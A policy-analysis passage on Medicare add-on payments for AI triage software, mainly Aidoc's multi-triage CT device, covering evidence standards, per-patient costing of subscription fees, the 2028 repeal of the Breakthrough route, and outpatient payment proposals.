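The obvious argument for triage software is earlier diagnosis. To support it, Aidoc would need evidence that radiologists diagnose conditions such as intestinal ischemia sooner with the device, and that the time saved changes treatment, for example by getting patients to surgery sooner. The study it gave the FDA measured neither time to diagnosis nor changes in treatment.

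Some research on older triage software comes closer to meeting CMS's standard. The Chicago study measured how much sooner reports arrived, and the Cedars-Sinai study found shorter hospital stays, one of the outcomes CMS lists. But both studies covered other products and conditions. With no published study of the multi-triage device in hospital use, Aidoc would probably have struggled to meet the standard in 2026.

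Under this standard, CMS accepts unpublished results and studies from other countries, and it does not require a randomised trial. A technology can qualify even if the condition is rare among Medicare patients and only some of the patients who have it benefit. Aidoc might therefore have built its case on the most urgent findings rather than all 11. A stepped-wedge study across a hospital network, measuring time to surgery or drainage, would have been a reasonable basis for an application.

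### The cost per patient of subscription software

A hospital has an invoice for each heart valve it implants, but it has to calculate the cost per patient of software with a yearly fee. It divides the fee by a number of patients, and the result depends heavily on which patients it counts.

Suppose a hospital pays an illustrative flat fee of $424,000 a year and the software analyses scans from 2,000 patients, at a cost of $212 each. If only 500 of them are inpatients and the hospital assigns the whole fee to those, the cost is $848 each. If the hospital scans 4,000 patients for the same fee, the cost falls to $106 each, which is less than the maximum add-on, still $137.53.

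CMS has acknowledged the problem since at least its 2021 rule. For 2027, it received several applications for subscription products and asked the public how to calculate a cost per case, including whether to update the figure every year with the latest subscriber data. It responded to commenters that AI and subscription software may differ from an item a hospital supplies during one stay, but did not adopt a general formula. In its response on the sepsis software, CMS said it reviews the estimated average cost per patient, the assumptions about use, and hospitals' coding records.

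Outsiders may be unable to check the result. CMS posts the applications online but withholds volume and cost figures that the applicant marks as confidential.

Medicare's add-on payment excludes capital costs, such as buying equipment. For a seizure-monitoring system, CMS counted the $1,500 fee for analysing recordings but none of the capital costs. A yearly subscription therefore fits these rules better than a large upfront purchase.

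The maximum payments for three AI products show little connection between price and the number of conditions covered. The average costs in the last column are calculated using the 65% rule.

| Software | What it looks for | Maximum add-on, fiscal year 2027 | Implied average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annalise Enterprise CTB Triage | A blockage that causes fluid to build up in the brain | $241.39 | $371 |
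| Aidoc's multi-triage device | 11 findings on body CT | $137.53 | $212 |
| Bayesian Health's sepsis software | Sepsis | $61.84 | $95 |

Annalise's software flags one condition and has qualified for a Medicare add-on payment since October 2024. Its implied cost per patient is 75% higher than that of Aidoc's device, which flags 11 conditions. Annalise may charge more, but the difference could also come from the number of patients used in each calculation.

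Hospitals claim the payment for Aidoc's device with a new procedure code, XEZ5XKC, for computer-aided triage and notification on CT of the chest, abdomen and pelvis. The code may be useful for research because it will show in Medicare's claims data which stays hospitals reported using the software for. Researchers could compare those patients' lengths of stay and deaths with those of similar patients elsewhere. But hospitals have little reason to record the code when a stay will not earn an add-on payment, so expensive stays will probably be overrepresented.

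### The end of the Breakthrough route

The CMS rule that approved Aidoc's payment also abolished the route Aidoc had used to obtain it. The repeal applies to applications for fiscal year 2028 onwards, so it does not cancel the 2027 approval. CMS had proposed the change in April and took comments until 9 June, according to HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Proposed Rule Summary* (2026).

CMS said the alternative route involved too limited an evaluation. It wants evidence that every technology with an add-on payment differs from existing ones and substantially improves diagnosis or treatment for Medicare patients. It expects this requirement to align spending more closely with value. The 16 products it approved through the alternative route for 2027 will cost an estimated $417.7 million that year. CMS also ended a similar exemption for devices that hospitals use in outpatient care.

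The American College of Cardiology (ACC) and other organisations objected, but the ACC reports that CMS went ahead anyway. A reasonable argument for the old route is that evidence that a device changes care has to come from hospitals that use it, and many hospitals will not buy a device without reimbursement. A temporary payment of at most 65% of the cost gets the device into use while still giving hospitals a reason to be selective.

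That argument would be stronger if hospitals had to collect the evidence in return, but the size of the add-on doesn't depend on whether they measure turnaround times or outcomes. Wide adoption can also make a good study harder, because hospitals that rely on alerts are reluctant to withhold them. The repeal seems justified for triage software in particular, because a hospital can measure waiting times within months, without following patients for years.

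The new policy gives Aidoc an advantage over later competitors. A company that applies for an add-on payment for a similar product for fiscal year 2028 must provide evidence of clinical improvement, which Aidoc never had to do. The change also affects Aidoc's plans, because First Read's Breakthrough designation will no longer exempt that tool from this requirement.

### Outpatients and emergency patients who go home

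The add-on covers only inpatients in traditional Medicare, which pays hospitals directly. It does not automatically apply to people in Medicare Advantage, the version run by private insurers, or to the many younger patients with other insurance. It also excludes small rural hospitals known as critical access hospitals, which Medicare pays under a different system, although hospitals with few radiologists may benefit most from triage software.

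A patient scanned in the emergency department and then admitted can qualify, because Medicare generally treats emergency care just before an admission as part of the stay. Patients who go home do not qualify, and those who stay overnight "under observation" usually don't either, because they count as outpatients. Many people with mild diverticulitis or a kidney stone are never admitted, so the hospital gets no add-on for them even if the software flags their scans correctly.

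In the earlier study of head scans, flagged outpatients had much shorter waits, but a flag made little difference to how long inpatients waited. If abdominal scans follow the same pattern, Medicare is paying extra for inpatients, who may benefit less than outpatients do.

CMS sets outpatient payment in a separate yearly rule. In July 2026 it proposed an interim policy for what it had called "Software as a Service" and now wants to call "Software as a Medical Service". According to Reed Smith's *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for Software as a Medical Service* (2026), the term covers software that supports clinical decisions by analysing data with algorithms. Medicare normally pays for an outpatient service at the rate for a group of clinically similar services. Under the proposal, CMS would temporarily move the software into "new technology" groups, which it uses for services that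 do not yet fit the other groups.

Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a blog on Medicare payment, counts 36 billing codes that would receive the new label. CMS would move 21 of them, which already earn a separate payment, into new technology groups at about their 2026 rates. A new marker, O1, would identify software that qualifies for separate payment. The blog calls this a "holding pen" because CMS has not yet chosen a long-term way to set prices.

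The proposal would therefore keep payments roughly stable for software that already has them. It would help Aidoc only if the multi-triage device could use one of the 36 codes or obtain a new one. Muoio (2026) reports in *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B* that CMS finalised the outpatient rule in early November and kept most of the major changes that hospitals had opposed. It is unclear whether CMS adopted the software policy.
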